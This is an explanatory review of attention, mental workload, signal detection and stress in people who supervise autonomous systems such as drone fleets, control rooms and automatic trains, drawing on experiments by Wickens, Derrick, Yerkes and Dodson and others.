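# Attention and Workload in People Who Supervise Autonomous Systems Under Time Pressure

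## What does supervising an autonomous system demand of a person?

Supervisory control is work in which a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Airline crews do this when the autopilot is flying, as do operators in nuclear control rooms. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the concept in 1978. *監視制御とは* (Inagaki, 2018), a short Japanese introduction to the subject, describes two layers of computer between the person and the vehicle or plant. The lower computer sits close to the equipment and uses feedback to keep correcting it. The upper one translates the person's instructions into commands and turns the returning signals into a readable display. A supervisor therefore usually works from a processed picture of events, which may be late or incomplete.

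The book chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares supervising an autonomous system to working through a "talented assistant". Before helping or overruling the system, the supervisor has to estimate its state, which takes attention even when no action is needed.

### One fault among several drones

An operator might be watching six delivery drones on a map when one sends an alert that a motor is drawing too much current. Until then, the operator has been monitoring, which means looking from drone to drone and comparing what each is doing with what it should be doing. Noticing the alert is detection. Diagnosis comes next, since a worn motor, a strong headwind and a bad sensor can all produce the same reading. The operator then decides whether the drone should carry on, turn back or land at once, and intervenes by sending the command and checking that the drone follows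 it. The other five drones need monitoring throughout.

In the United States, one pilot still needs a waiver to control several small drones at once, according to Stack (2026), in *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations*, a presentation by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue a final rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, and the rule has been under regulatory review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Under the proposed rule, the FAA would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The training company Pilot Institute reads the proposal as allowing a "flight coordinator" to monitor several aircraft at once.

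Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, model oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the effect of the intervention. In their model, monitoring works only if the relevant information reaches the overseer in time and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires authority, skill and an action that is still feasible. An operator who correctly diagnoses a failing motor, but whose console has no command for an emergency landing, is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns for similar reasons that adding a person to an automated process does not in itself produce better outcomes.

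### Approving, vetoing and answering requests

The person's share of this loop depends on who has to act first. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the person overrides it within a set time. Other systems work alone and call for a person only when they fail or reach a situation they can't handle. Remote assistance for robotaxis works roughly this way.

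These arrangements differ most in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. A system that needs consent stops and waits. A system that acts unless vetoed goes ahead, so a distracted supervisor in effect approves everything. Where the supervisor only answers requests, a fault that the machine fails to recognise produces no request, and the supervisor may have no reason to look.

In *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2023) had 44 students run a simulated nuclear control room, either approving every step the automation proposed (consent) or letting it proceed unless they vetoed a step (exception). The researchers expected exception to be less work, but average workload was 22.21 on a 100-point scale under consent and 25.43 under exception, a small difference given standard deviations of about 15. Ratings of time pressure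 averaged 19.14 under consent and 28.06 under exception. The time limit on vetoes could explain that gap, but individual ratings varied so widely that chance could too. Lin and colleagues suggest that the level of automation changes how operators divide their attention among the parts of the job, so a machine that does more may not leave the person with less to do.

### Attention, workload and time

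Attentional capacity is how much information a person can take in and act on in a given time. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental resources that their current tasks require. Spare capacity is the attention left over. While all six drones fly normally, the operator has plenty of spare capacity and uses some of it to deal with the motor alert.

A person is overloaded when tasks demand more than they can give, and some tasks are then done late, badly or not at all. Overload is hard to predict from performance, because people can absorb extra demand by trying harder and can protect important tasks at the expense of minor ones. As Lin and colleagues note, workload can therefore rise without any visible drop in performance. The level of demand that causes overload also varies. According to multiple resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, tasks interfere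 more when they draw on the same kinds of mental resource, so an operator can run out of one kind while others go unused.

Time is easier to count. Derrick and Wickens (1984), in *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, list among the existing definitions of workload a simple ratio, which serves here as the measure of time pressure:

time pressure = time required ÷ time available

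Suppose the drone with the faulty motor must start its landing within 60 seconds. The operator needs 6 seconds to read the alert, 14 to check the wind and the sensor, 10 to choose a landing site and 6 to send the command. These tasks take 36 of the 60 seconds, a ratio of 0.6. If the operator must also spend 18 seconds judging a detour for a second drone, the total rises to 54 seconds and the ratio to 0.9. If a third drone then requires 15 seconds of attention within the same minute, the ratio reaches 1.15, and nine seconds of work no longer fit. The operator can skip the wind check, leave a drone waiting or land the faulty one late.

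The ratio is a crude measure. It assumes that the operator does one thing at a time, although people can sometimes overlap tasks, and it counts a second of easy work the same as a second of hard work. It also leaves out the time the operator needs to recall what a drone was doing before an interruption, unless the analyst adds it. The time required is often unknown at the start. Checking a sensor may take 14 seconds, or several minutes if the readings conflict.

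### Monitoring as signal detection

A drone's motor can draw more current because it is failing or because of a headwind, so a healthy drone and a failing one can show the same reading. Signal detection theory deals with judgements like this, where evidence of a real event overlaps with ordinary noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and staying silent about one is a miss. Reporting a fault that does not exist is a false alarm, and staying silent when there is no fault is a correct rejection.

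The theory separates two things that a simple count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty cases from healthy ones. Response bias is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a fault. The usual model, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also adopts, assumes that the evidence in both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity (*d′*) and bias (*c*) are then:

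*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. A *d′* of zero means the operator is guessing, and a positive *c* means the operator is reluctant to report a fault. The table shows the results for three imaginary operators who each have a *d′* of 2 and see 10,000 readings, 100 of them from real faults.

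| Operator | Bias (*c*) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to report | −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 93 | about 3,050 |
| Neutral | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84 | about 1,570 |
| Slow to report | +0.5 | 69% | 7% | 69 | about 660 |

The operators are equally good at telling a fault from a headwind. Urging the slow one to be more vigilant may only lead that person to catch more faults while raising thousands more false alarms. To catch more faults without more false alarms, operators have to get better at telling the two apart (a higher *d′*), for instance through a clearer display or better training. Because real faults are rare here, even the most reluctant operator raises nearly ten false alarms for every fault caught.

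The best bias depends on the consequences of each type of error. When an automatic train has to detect people on the track, a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm may cause only needless braking and a delay. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) contrasts this asymmetry with earlier experiments, in which a machine's false alarms often harmed people's performance and their trust in the machine more than its misses did. Most of those experiments used difficult detection tasks. In a study with errors that were easy to see, misses and false alarms affected trust about equally. The supervisor of such a train acts as a second detector after the machine, with their own sensitivity and bias.

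The meaning of a hit rate also depends on what counts as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* defines a hit as accepting correct advice from an AI system after first disagreeing with it, and a false alarm as accepting wrong advice. By that definition, someone who always accepts the advice has a perfect hit rate but catches none of the system's errors.

### Measuring workload

No instrument measures workload directly, so researchers most often ask people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the ratings are combined into an overall score. It is quick, but a low overall score can hide a high demand of one kind. In Lin and colleagues' research, thirty expert operators rated the overall workload of a conventional control room at only 27.92, but they rated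 the demand on spatial attention at 76.97 on another questionnaire, which covered kinds of mental processing.

A secondary task measures spare capacity. The drone operator might have to press a key at every tone while supervising the fleet. Yeh and Wickens (1984) explain in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* that the extra task absorbs whatever capacity the main task leaves, so slower or less accurate key presses indicate a heavier main task. The method works only if both tasks need the same kind of resource, so a listening task may reveal nothing about the workload of a job that strains the eyes.

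Bodily measures of workload don't require an extra task. The interval between heartbeats normally varies, partly because the heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. Under sustained mental demand the intervals tend to become more even, but posture, movement and body temperature also affect them. Eye trackers record where an operator looks and how wide the pupils open. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light.

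These measures often disagree, and Derrick and Wickens designed an experiment to find out why. They recruited 22 young men and analysed complete data from 19. The participants did four tasks: keeping an unstable cursor centred with a joystick, searching a screen for a word, remembering letters they heard, and judging the pitch of tones. They did an easy and a hard version of each task, then did the easy versions in pairs, including each task paired with itself, which made 18 set-ups in all.

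Performance was 3.35 units lower on hard tracking alone than on easy tracking, on a scale adjusted for how much scores on each task normally vary. Combining easy tracking with tone judgement lowered it by only 0.92 units. Yet when participants ranked all 18 set-ups from easiest to hardest, they ranked the combination as harder, at an average of 13.00 against 9.05 for hard tracking. Effort ratings were similar, averaging 5.26 for hard tracking and 5.16 for the combination on an eight-point scale, and heart variability fell by almost the same amount in both. Across the whole experiment, pairing two different tasks instead of doubling one task improved performance and left effort ratings about the same, while heart variability indicated a higher load.

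Yeh and Wickens found the same central pattern in three more experiments with tracking and memory tasks. Workload ratings rose mainly with the number of tasks a person did at once, whereas performance suffered more from the difficulty of a single task. They explain this by proposing that people can report only what passes through working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Coordinating two tasks occupies that store even when the tasks barely interfere, so doing both feels demanding even though both go well. Their theory also predicted that people would underrate the work of making responses compared with perceiving and thinking, but people did not.

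These were short laboratory tasks, and nobody in them supervised an autonomous machine. But Derrick and Wickens point to similar reversals in aircraft cockpits. In one series of tests, pilots twice preferred a new head-up display, although they bombed less accurately with it than with the old one. In another, pilots ranked three displays in the exact reverse order of how well they performed with them. A company could make the same mistake if it chose its drone console by asking operators which one felt less demanding. Operators' ratings may still deserve some weight, even where performance is good, because an operator whose working memory is already filled by coordinating six drones may have little left for another problem.

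## Which tasks compete for the same attention?

An operator who is dealing with one drone's faulty motor may also have to plan a detour for another drone and take in a weather report. Suppose the detour takes 18 seconds to plan and the report takes 12 seconds to hear or read. Doing one after the other takes 30 seconds, while overlapping them perfectly takes 18. Psychologists have three main theories of what stops people from doing two things at once, and the theories differ on how much the operator can overlap these tasks.

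### One channel, one pool or several

According to bottleneck theory, or single-channel theory, some stage of thinking can handle only one task at a time, so a second task has to wait. Donald Broadbent and Alan Welford were among its early proponents. On this view, time is the only limited resource, and the operator needs the full 30 seconds. The simple ratio of time required to time available is based on the same assumption.

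Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people respond to two signals in quick succession. The closer together the signals are, the longer people take to respond to the second. In later experiments, Harold Pashler traced this delay to a bottleneck in choosing a response (described in Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003, *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*). A person may therefore perceive the second signal and still be unable to decide how to respond to it.

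Supervisors sometimes behave in the same way. In 1986 Moray and Rotenberg had people monitor four simulated hydraulic systems, and participants took much longer to notice a second failure that came 75 seconds after the first. But this may partly be a matter of preference. In a later experiment, most participants didn't use an option to stabilise one faulty system temporarily while they repaired another. Liao and Moray (1993) built a simulation that assumed people do one thing at a time. It predicted performance fairly well when participants did four tasks together, although they had to let go of the joystick, and so stop steering, to answer. With only two tasks, participants sometimes did better than predicted, so they must have overlapped some of the work.

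Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people have a general pool of mental effort. Harder tasks draw more from the pool, and people can do two tasks at once if the pool holds enough effort for both. People can also put in more effort when the stakes rise. An operator dealing with a detour and a weather report may finish both in 18 seconds if the detour is simple, but a complicated detour leaves too little effort for the report. In this theory, hearing the report has no advantage over reading it if both are equally hard. Kahneman acknowledged that some interference between tasks had other causes, which he called structural.

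Multiple resource theory makes those structural causes central. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens describes comparing more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. Tasks interfered less when they used different mental structures, and in some of those pairs, making one task harder did not worsen performance on the other. A single pool of effort doesn't easily explain this, because the harder task should have taken effort away from the other one. David Navon and Daniel Gopher had worked out the mathematics of several separate pools in 1979, and Wickens proposed what the pools were. The theory predicts that the operator who listens to the weather report while looking at the map will finish in closer to 18 seconds, while the one who has to read the report will finish in closer to 30.

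### Four dimensions

Wickens sorts tasks along four dimensions, each with two levels. The first is the stage of processing. Perceiving and thinking share one set of resources, while choosing and carrying out an action use another. An operator can steer a camera through a familiar movement while watching a gauge, but comparing two sets of sensor readings competes with watching the gauge because both tasks use the first set of resources.

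The second dimension is the code, which is either spatial or verbal. Judging whether two flight paths will cross is spatial, and remembering a drone's call sign is verbal. The distinction also applies to actions, so moving a joystick is spatial and speaking is verbal. An operator who is steering can therefore describe a fault aloud more easily than they can type in a new position with the other hand.

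Modality, the third dimension, separates seeing from hearing and applies only to perception. The fourth applies only to seeing and separates focal from ambient vision. Focal vision, mostly at the centre of the gaze, reads text and recognises symbols. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and picks up movement and orientation. Someone driving a vehicle remotely can use ambient vision to hold the lane while glancing down at a message, but they cannot read two messages at once.

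Tasks that use different mental resources are easier to do together, but they can still interfere with each other. A spoken alert and a video picture both require perception, and the alert also competes for verbal resources with any text the operator is reading. He, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* that sound relieves the eyes, but the listener still has to interpret it and choose a response. In their study, sixteen people in virtual reality used a robot arm to collect lunar rocks while monitoring sounds. They either steered the arm with a joystick or looked at a target and pressed a button, after which the arm did the rest. The second method cut the average time per rock from 47.65 to 18.43 seconds, and extra monitoring slowed it proportionally less, but people who steered by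 hand placed rocks more accurately when the task required precision. Automating the steering removed some of the thinking and responding, which moving information from the screen to sound would not have done.

The scheme does not include touch, which Wickens lists among the things still to add. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone as other vehicles closed in on it. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to indicate where the hazards were, or both. They rated their situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next) higher with the vest than with the screens alone, even when the screens were off, and they did not report a higher workload. Under multiple resource theory, the vest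 would have helped by reducing the demand on vision. But people with only the screens had to find the hazard among four camera views, while the vest indicated its location directly, so the vest may have helped because it gave a better clue. The ratings also measure how aware people felt, which can differ from how much they knew.

### Scoring a pair of tasks

Wickens's simplest calculation turns the theory into a score from 0 to 8:

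interference = demand of task A + demand of task B + number of dimensions shared

An automatic task has a demand score of 0, an easy task 1 and a difficult task 2. A pair of tasks then gets one point for each of the four dimensions on which both use the same resource.

Suppose an operator is searching a drone's video feed for people on the ground, a difficult task with a demand of 2, when an alert arrives that is easy to understand, with a demand of 1. The two demands add up to 3. If the alert is a line of text, it shares the stage (perceiving and thinking), the modality (seeing) and the visual channel (focal vision) with the video. It differs in code, because searching the picture is spatial and reading is verbal. That makes three shared dimensions and a total of 6. A spoken alert shares only the stage, for a total of 4. The same rules give scores for two other designs:

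| Alert during the video search | Demand | Shared dimensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol whose position on a map shows where the fault is | 3 | Stage, code, modality, focal vision | 7 |
| Line of text | 3 | Stage, modality, focal vision | 6 |
| Tone that seems to come from the fault's direction | 3 | Stage, code | 5 |
| Spoken message | 3 | Stage | 4 |

The scores rank the designs by expected interference. They don't mean that a text alert is one and a half times as disruptive as a spoken one, and they don't give a time in seconds. They also depend on the analyst's ratings. Rating the video search as easy would lower every total by one point and leave the order unchanged. But if the spoken message were long and hard to remember, its demand would be 2 and its total would be 5, the same as the tone. The calculation treats every shared dimension as equally harmful, although a person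 looking in the wrong place may miss a text alert altogether.

### Phone numbers at the wheel

Horrey and Wickens tested a more detailed version in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control* (2003). Twenty-five people drove a simulator along city streets, straight country roads and winding ones while reading back phone numbers. The numbers appeared just below the horizon or on a screen near the middle of the dashboard, or came through the speakers. The three kinds of road and three ways of presenting the numbers made nine conditions.

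This version divides attention into eight resources, including focal vision, verbal thinking and spoken response. The researchers rated how much of each resource a task needed and used a table of conflict scores, which ranged from 0.2 for resources with little in common to 1.0 for giving two spoken answers at once, which is impossible. City driving had a total demand of 6 and straight country driving 4. The phone task had a demand of 3 with the numbers near the horizon, 4 with the dashboard screen and 6 with speech. Although speech had the highest demand, it conflicted less with driving.

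Horrey and Wickens then compared the predicted interference with how much worse drivers did at each task when they combined the two. The model accounted for 98% of the variance between conditions in response times to road hazards, 85% in response times to the phone numbers, and only 2% in lane keeping. Wickens's 2008 article gives 92% for the phone numbers, but this is probably the correlation, since 0.92 is the square root of 0.85.

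One explanation for the failure is that drivers protected their lane keeping and let their performance on other tasks decline. This is consistent with their instructions to put safe control first, but those instructions also gave priority to avoiding hazards, and responses to hazards slowed. Wickens later added that drivers can keep their lane with ambient vision while looking down, and that the 2003 model lacked a separate channel for ambient vision. However, the model did include a simplified version of the distinction between ambient and focal vision.

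The 98% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Hazards were rare, so Horrey and Wickens averaged them over the three kinds of road, which left only three data points. If the predictions were unrelated to the results, three points would still fit a rising or falling line this well about 9% of the time, assuming normally distributed data. The 85% uses all nine conditions and is harder to attribute to chance. But these conditions reuse the same drivers, roads and displays, and the researchers applied the model to an experiment whose results they had already reported. Using the model to rate new displays before anyone drove with them would be a harder test.

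### Two drones and a ground robot

Wickens, Dixon and Chang tested the three theories against each other in a task closer to supervision. Thirty-six student pilots flew one mission with a single simulated drone and another with two, each drone on its own monitor. They had to fly to a series of targets and describe them, search the ground for camouflaged bunkers on the way, and watch four gauges for failures. Twelve pilots had only visual displays, twelve heard the flight instructions and an alarm for each failure, and twelve had a fully reliable autopilot.

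| Help | Drones | Failures noticed | Average time to notice | Bunkers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 85% | 7.2 s | 57% |
| None | 2 | 73% | 10.9 s | 40% |
| Sound | 1 | 92% | 3.6 s | 45% |
| Sound | 2 | 98% | 3.9 s | 28% |
| Autopilot | 1 | 93% | 8.3 s | 92% |
| Autopilot | 2 | 83% | 11.2 s | 79% |

The results only partly fit a bottleneck. When both drones needed attention at once, pilots generally took longer in total than if they had finished one job before starting the other, so they lost time by switching back and forth. Under a strict bottleneck, a second job would also have to wait until the first was done, so each second earlier it arrived would add a second to its delay. The pilots' response times did not show this pattern. In the few cases where pilots with sound had to handle a failure on one drone while inspecting a target on the other, they finished in less than the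 combined time of the two jobs, as if the jobs had partly overlapped.

Wickens and colleagues tested the single-pool theory by adding up the tasks' demands in each of the six combinations of help and number of drones. The totals correlated strongly with the share of bunkers found (0.93), but weakly with how many failures pilots noticed (0.49) and how fast they noticed them (0.18). The theory fails for the gauges because it doesn't distinguish seeing from hearing, and the alarm made the biggest difference to monitoring them. The theory explains the effect of motivation better. In an earlier experiment without prizes, alarms gave little help while pilots were inspecting a target, apparently because of attentional narrowing. This time the best two pilots in each group of six won $10 and $5, and the problem largely disappeared. Wickens and colleagues think the prizes made pilots try harder, as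 Kahneman's theory would predict, though they are comparing two separate experiments.

Multiple resource theory explains why the alarm helped, but so does the fact that the alarm made the problem easier to notice. Without sound, pilots had to spot a bar drifting slowly into a red zone, often on a display they weren't looking at. No group had a flashing visual alarm, which would have shown how much of the gain came from using hearing. The two monitors were also more than 30 degrees apart, so pilots usually had to turn their heads to look from one to the other. In a 1980 review, Wickens found that splitting tasks between eye and ear worked better in 13 of 18 experiments, particularly when the visual displays were far apart. Part of the benefit of sound may therefore be that people don't have to look around as much.

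Pilots with sound found no more bunkers than those without, though they should have if sound frees attention for the remaining visual tasks. The autopilot group found far more, partly because it flew straighter and so passed over more of them. But even among bunkers that crossed the screen in the two-drone missions, pilots with the autopilot found 79%, against 52% for those without help. Automating a task helped pilots with the rest of the job, while the benefit of moving a task from sight to sound was mostly limited to that task.

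Sixty students operating a simulated ground robot showed much the same pattern. They drove the robot along a route with a joystick, watched its video for armed people and checked a map for symbols that appeared, vanished or moved. The two watching tasks made heavy demands on focal vision, while the driving was fairly easy. Thirty-one students heard a sound whenever the map changed, and the other 29 had a driving aid. Each group identified about 44% of the map changes without its aid. With the aids on, the sound group identified 64% and the driving-aid group 48%. This supports the advice to relieve whichever resource is under most strain. Yet the students with sound spotted no more armed people than the others, so there was little sign that the sound also helped them watch the video. They also rated time pressure at 65 on a 100-point scale, against 51 for those with the driving aid, and effort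 at 74 against 62. They may have tried harder because the sound alerted them to changes they would otherwise have missed.

### Which task gives way?

The experiments with sound show a gap in the theory, which predicts how much two tasks will interfere but not which one people will do worse. Wickens and colleagues suggest that pilots gave the attention they had freed up to the gauges instead of the bunkers. That is plausible, but they could have offered a similar explanation if performance had improved on the bunkers and not on the gauges.

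Wickens treats the division of attention between tasks as a separate component of the theory, alongside demand and overlap. In the laboratory, experimenters can control it by telling people which task comes first. At work, interruptions and sudden sounds can draw attention away from what matters most. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, used 31 experiments to build a separate model of whether people stay with their current task or switch when they have too many to do at once. In many of these experiments, participants had to do two tasks equally often and in random order, so they should have switched half the time, but on average they switched only about 40% of the time. Given a choice between an easier and a harder task, they picked the easier one 63% of the time.

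There is less evidence about other influences. People seem more likely to switch to a task that is interesting, important or hard to overlook, but in one set of experiments participants favored a noticeable, easy task over one they considered more interesting and important. Under this model, an operator diagnosing a motor fault may stay with it too long, then turn to a routine request with a loud chime before a quieter warning that is harder to deal with. However, most of the underlying experiments used brief laboratory tasks, and few actually overloaded participants.

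Wickens describes other limits of multiple resource theory. The theory matters mainly when an operator is overloaded. While the operator has capacity to spare, adding an easy task has little effect on performance, whichever resource it uses, and when a single task is too hard by itself, no other task is competing with it. The theory also doesn't specify when overload begins. Researchers have no common scale for locating this "red line", so a company can use the scores to choose between text and speech, but not to decide whether one operator can handle a seventh drone.

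The calculation also has no term for stress. Unless the analyst changes the rating, the video search has a demand of 2 both on a calm morning and when a drone is falling towards a crowd. If stress makes people concentrate on a few cues, or if capacity shrinks when there is little to do, two tasks could interfere to very different degrees in these situations even though their score is the same.

### Do mental resources exist?

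A theory of resources can too easily explain both interference between tasks and its absence. Suppose an operator misses a text alert while watching a video. The explanation is that both tasks draw on the same limited resource, but the evidence for that resource is the interference itself. If the tasks hadn't interfered, the explanation would be that they used different resources, or that the shared resource was sufficient for both.

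David Navon, who had helped to found the theory, made this objection in *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* (1984). The title refers to the folk tale in which a traveller makes good soup from a stone and whatever vegetables the villagers add, though the stone contributes nothing. Navon argued that many effects psychologists attribute to limited resources are just as likely without them. He applied this even to three tests that researchers considered especially telling, which examine whether making a task harder matters more when fewer resources are available for it. He would accept some circularity in a concept that explained and predicted a wide range of findings, but he thought resources might be "excess baggage" if they failed to do that.

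Wickens's 2008 article doesn't answer Navon directly, but it suggests a reply. Wickens chose the four dimensions to match known divisions in the brain, such as that between the visual and auditory areas, and to match choices that designers face, such as whether to use a keyboard or a voice. An analyst limited to these dimensions can't invent a new resource whenever two tasks don't interfere, so the theory makes predictions that can fail. *Primary task disruption from multiple in-vehicle systems* (2002) reports such a failure. When the researchers carefully controlled how much information drivers received, a second task disrupted driving equally whichever sense it used.

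Defenders of the theory can still explain such a result by saying that the drivers protected one task, that the sound grabbed their attention, or that the analyst rated the demand wrongly. Any of these may be true, but unless someone measures priorities and demand separately, the explanations are circular in the way Navon criticized. Adding more resources creates the same problem. David Boles's version has 17, and the review *A summary of resource theories from a behavioral perspective* warns that multiple resources could become "too loose a set of faculties". The same review finds that the predictions of a single pool failed, so returning to Kahneman's simpler theory would not easily solve the problem. Navon (1998), in *Is it processing capacity that is being defined?*, still doubted that psychologists needed resource theory at all.

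Wickens accepts that similar tasks can also interfere because people mix up their contents, for example when they read one set of digits while remembering another. An operator might confuse two drones' altitudes for this reason even with plenty of attention to spare.

*Imagine No Resources* (2026) rejects limited capacity as the basis of attention. It shows that models with unlimited, limited or fixed capacity can all reproduce the drop in performance under a heavier load. It instead treats attention as a choice among competing signals, in which the brain boosts some signals and then divides each one by the total. In a simplified case with six drones and equally strong signals, each drone's signal makes up a sixth of the total. With twelve drones, each share falls to a twelfth, even though no mental resource has been used up. If the operator's brain boosts one of the six signals to five times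 the strength of each of the others, that signal makes up half the total.

To keep an operator from missing an alert, a designer who follows this account would make the faulty drone stand out from the other five, while one who follows multiple resource theory would move the alert to a sense the operator is not using. An alarm in a quiet control room both stands out and uses a free sense, so experiments that compare an alarm with a silent gauge cannot show which theory is right.

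## What do stress and time pressure do to attention?

Some researchers use the word "stress" for conditions such as noise, heat or a deadline, and others use it for the body's response to them. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a review for NASA, uses a definition that the psychologist Joseph McGrath proposed in 1976. By that definition, stress depends on how much a person thinks the situation demands, how well they think they can cope, and how much coping matters to them. An operator with a failing drone is under stress if they doubt they can land it in time and care about the outcome. An operator who has landed many failing drones may feel little stress.

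The definition depends on perception, so a supervisor who hasn't noticed a fault feels no stress about it. In *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, Yates, Klatzky and Young give the example of a surgical attendant who doesn't know that a heart monitor is malfunctioning and so sees no threat to the patient. The definition also separates stress from workload, because a busy operator who is confident of coping has a high workload but little stress.

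### Two effects of a deadline

A deadline affects people directly by leaving them less time, which would limit even a calm person, and indirectly by making them anxious, which can take attention away from the task. In the earlier drone example, the operator needed 54 of the available 60 seconds to deal with two drones, a ratio of 0.9. If anxiety made every step take a fifth longer, the same work would need about 65 seconds, raising the ratio to 1.08, and the operator would run out of time.

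Hendy, Farrell and East proposed in 2001 that everything that affects workload does so through time pressure. As Staal describes their model, they divide the amount of information in a task by the rate at which a person can process it, then by the time available. Anxiety would count as a slower processing rate. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the result doesn't show whether an operator is anxious or has too little time. An anxious operator may need more confidence, while one with too little time may need a later deadline.

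Few studies separate the direct effect of having less time from the indirect effect of feeling anxious about it. Experimenters usually impose a deadline and measure performance, but a tighter deadline changes both the time people have and how they feel. To separate the effects, researchers would have to vary the time and the stakes independently and measure how anxious people became. They would see mostly the direct effect in people with a short deadline and nothing to lose, and mostly the indirect effect in people who had ample time but believed it was short.

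A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues, which Staal summarises, found that both speed and accuracy suffered badly when experimenters shortened the time available. When experimenters only told people to work as fast as possible, people worked somewhat faster and were even slightly more accurate. This suggests that lost time causes much of the decline in performance, though an instruction to hurry may not make anyone anxious.

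A deadline in a laboratory may not cause much anxiety. Yates and colleagues discuss a 1986 experiment in which Rothstein taught students to predict a number from the heights of two bars, then gave half of them only six seconds per prediction. The students with the deadline weighted the two bars more unequally. They missed enough responses to suggest that they doubted they could keep up. In McGrath's terms, the demand was high but the importance of coping was low, because the students had little to lose except perhaps some pride.

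### The inverted U

According to the best-known theory of stress and performance, people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. Arousal is how activated the nervous system is, on a scale from sleep to high alert. A graph of performance against arousal looks like an upside-down U. By this theory, a drone operator would miss faults both when drowsy and when frantic.

Textbooks trace this curve to *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908). Yerkes and Dodson trained forty mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one by giving them an electric shock when they chose the black box. They varied the strength of the shock and made the boxes easier or harder to tell apart, then counted how many tests each mouse needed before it stopped making mistakes.

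| Telling the boxes apart | Shock strengths tried | Mice per strength | Strength with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | 420 units, the strongest |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | About 300 units, the middle one |
| Hard | 4 | 2 | 195 units, the second weakest |

In Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 experiment, the easy task produced no inverted U, since mice generally learned it faster as the shocks became stronger. The other two tasks did, but the hard one used only two mice per shock strength. Yerkes and Dodson concluded that the best shock strength falls as the task gets harder, which the popular curve leaves out. They measured how fast mice learned, not how well trained animals performed, and they didn't measure stress or arousal. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traces how the law changed after 1908, and Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, call the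 original experiment "more cited than read" and only tangentially relevant to people under stress.

Arousal is also too simple an explanation. Donald Broadbent reported in 1963 that sleep loss made people slower but not less accurate, while noise and heat made them less accurate but not slower. Heat impaired performance early in a task, and noise impaired it late. If all these conditions worked by raising or lowering arousal, their effects should have been more alike.

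The evidence for the inverted-U curve is mixed. Some studies of heat found that performance first improved and then declined, but in 1996 Westman and Eden tested the curve against a steady decline, and their results supported the decline. The theory is also hard to refute unless researchers measure arousal separately, because they can place any good result near the top of the curve and any bad one on either slope.

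### Narrowed attention

In 1959 J. A. Easterbrook argued that people use fewer cues as arousal rises, which could produce an inverted U between arousal and performance. At first they drop cues that don't matter, so performance improves. As arousal rises further, they start to drop cues they need, and performance gets worse. A hard task usually requires more cues than an easy one, so performance on it should suffer sooner.

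Suppose a drone console shows ten pieces of information and the operator needs four of them to land safely. An operator who narrows their attention to the six most relevant pieces ignores only information they don't need. If they narrow it to three, they may land the drone without checking the wind. If a second drone fails and the operator needs seven pieces of information, attending to six is no longer enough.

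Much of the evidence for attentional narrowing is indirect. Callaway and Dembo (1958) asked people to judge the size of objects while they had one foot in ice water, or after they had inhaled amyl nitrite, which makes the heart race. Both groups judged the objects to be larger than other participants did. Judging size usually requires cues from the surroundings, such as shadows and the positions of other objects, so the researchers inferred that these people had concentrated on the object itself.

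In Bacon's 1974 experiment, people tracking a moving target under the threat of electric shock took in less at the edges but did not clearly take in more at the centre. Kohn found in 1954 that people under the same threat remembered the main features of a story better than its details, though this may reflect memory as well as attention.

In an experiment closer to supervision, Entin and Serfaty (1990) had military personnel in a combat simulation tell friendly submarines from hostile ones. Under time pressure, participants looked for less information, identified submarines less accurately, and preferred a consultant's opinion to raw sensor data on hard decisions.

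Narrowing attention helps when the cues people ignore are irrelevant. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself, which may be the name of another colour. Houston found in 1969 that people did this better in noise, apparently because they concentrated on the ink. Similarly, a drone operator who ignores routine messages during an emergency landing may land more safely.

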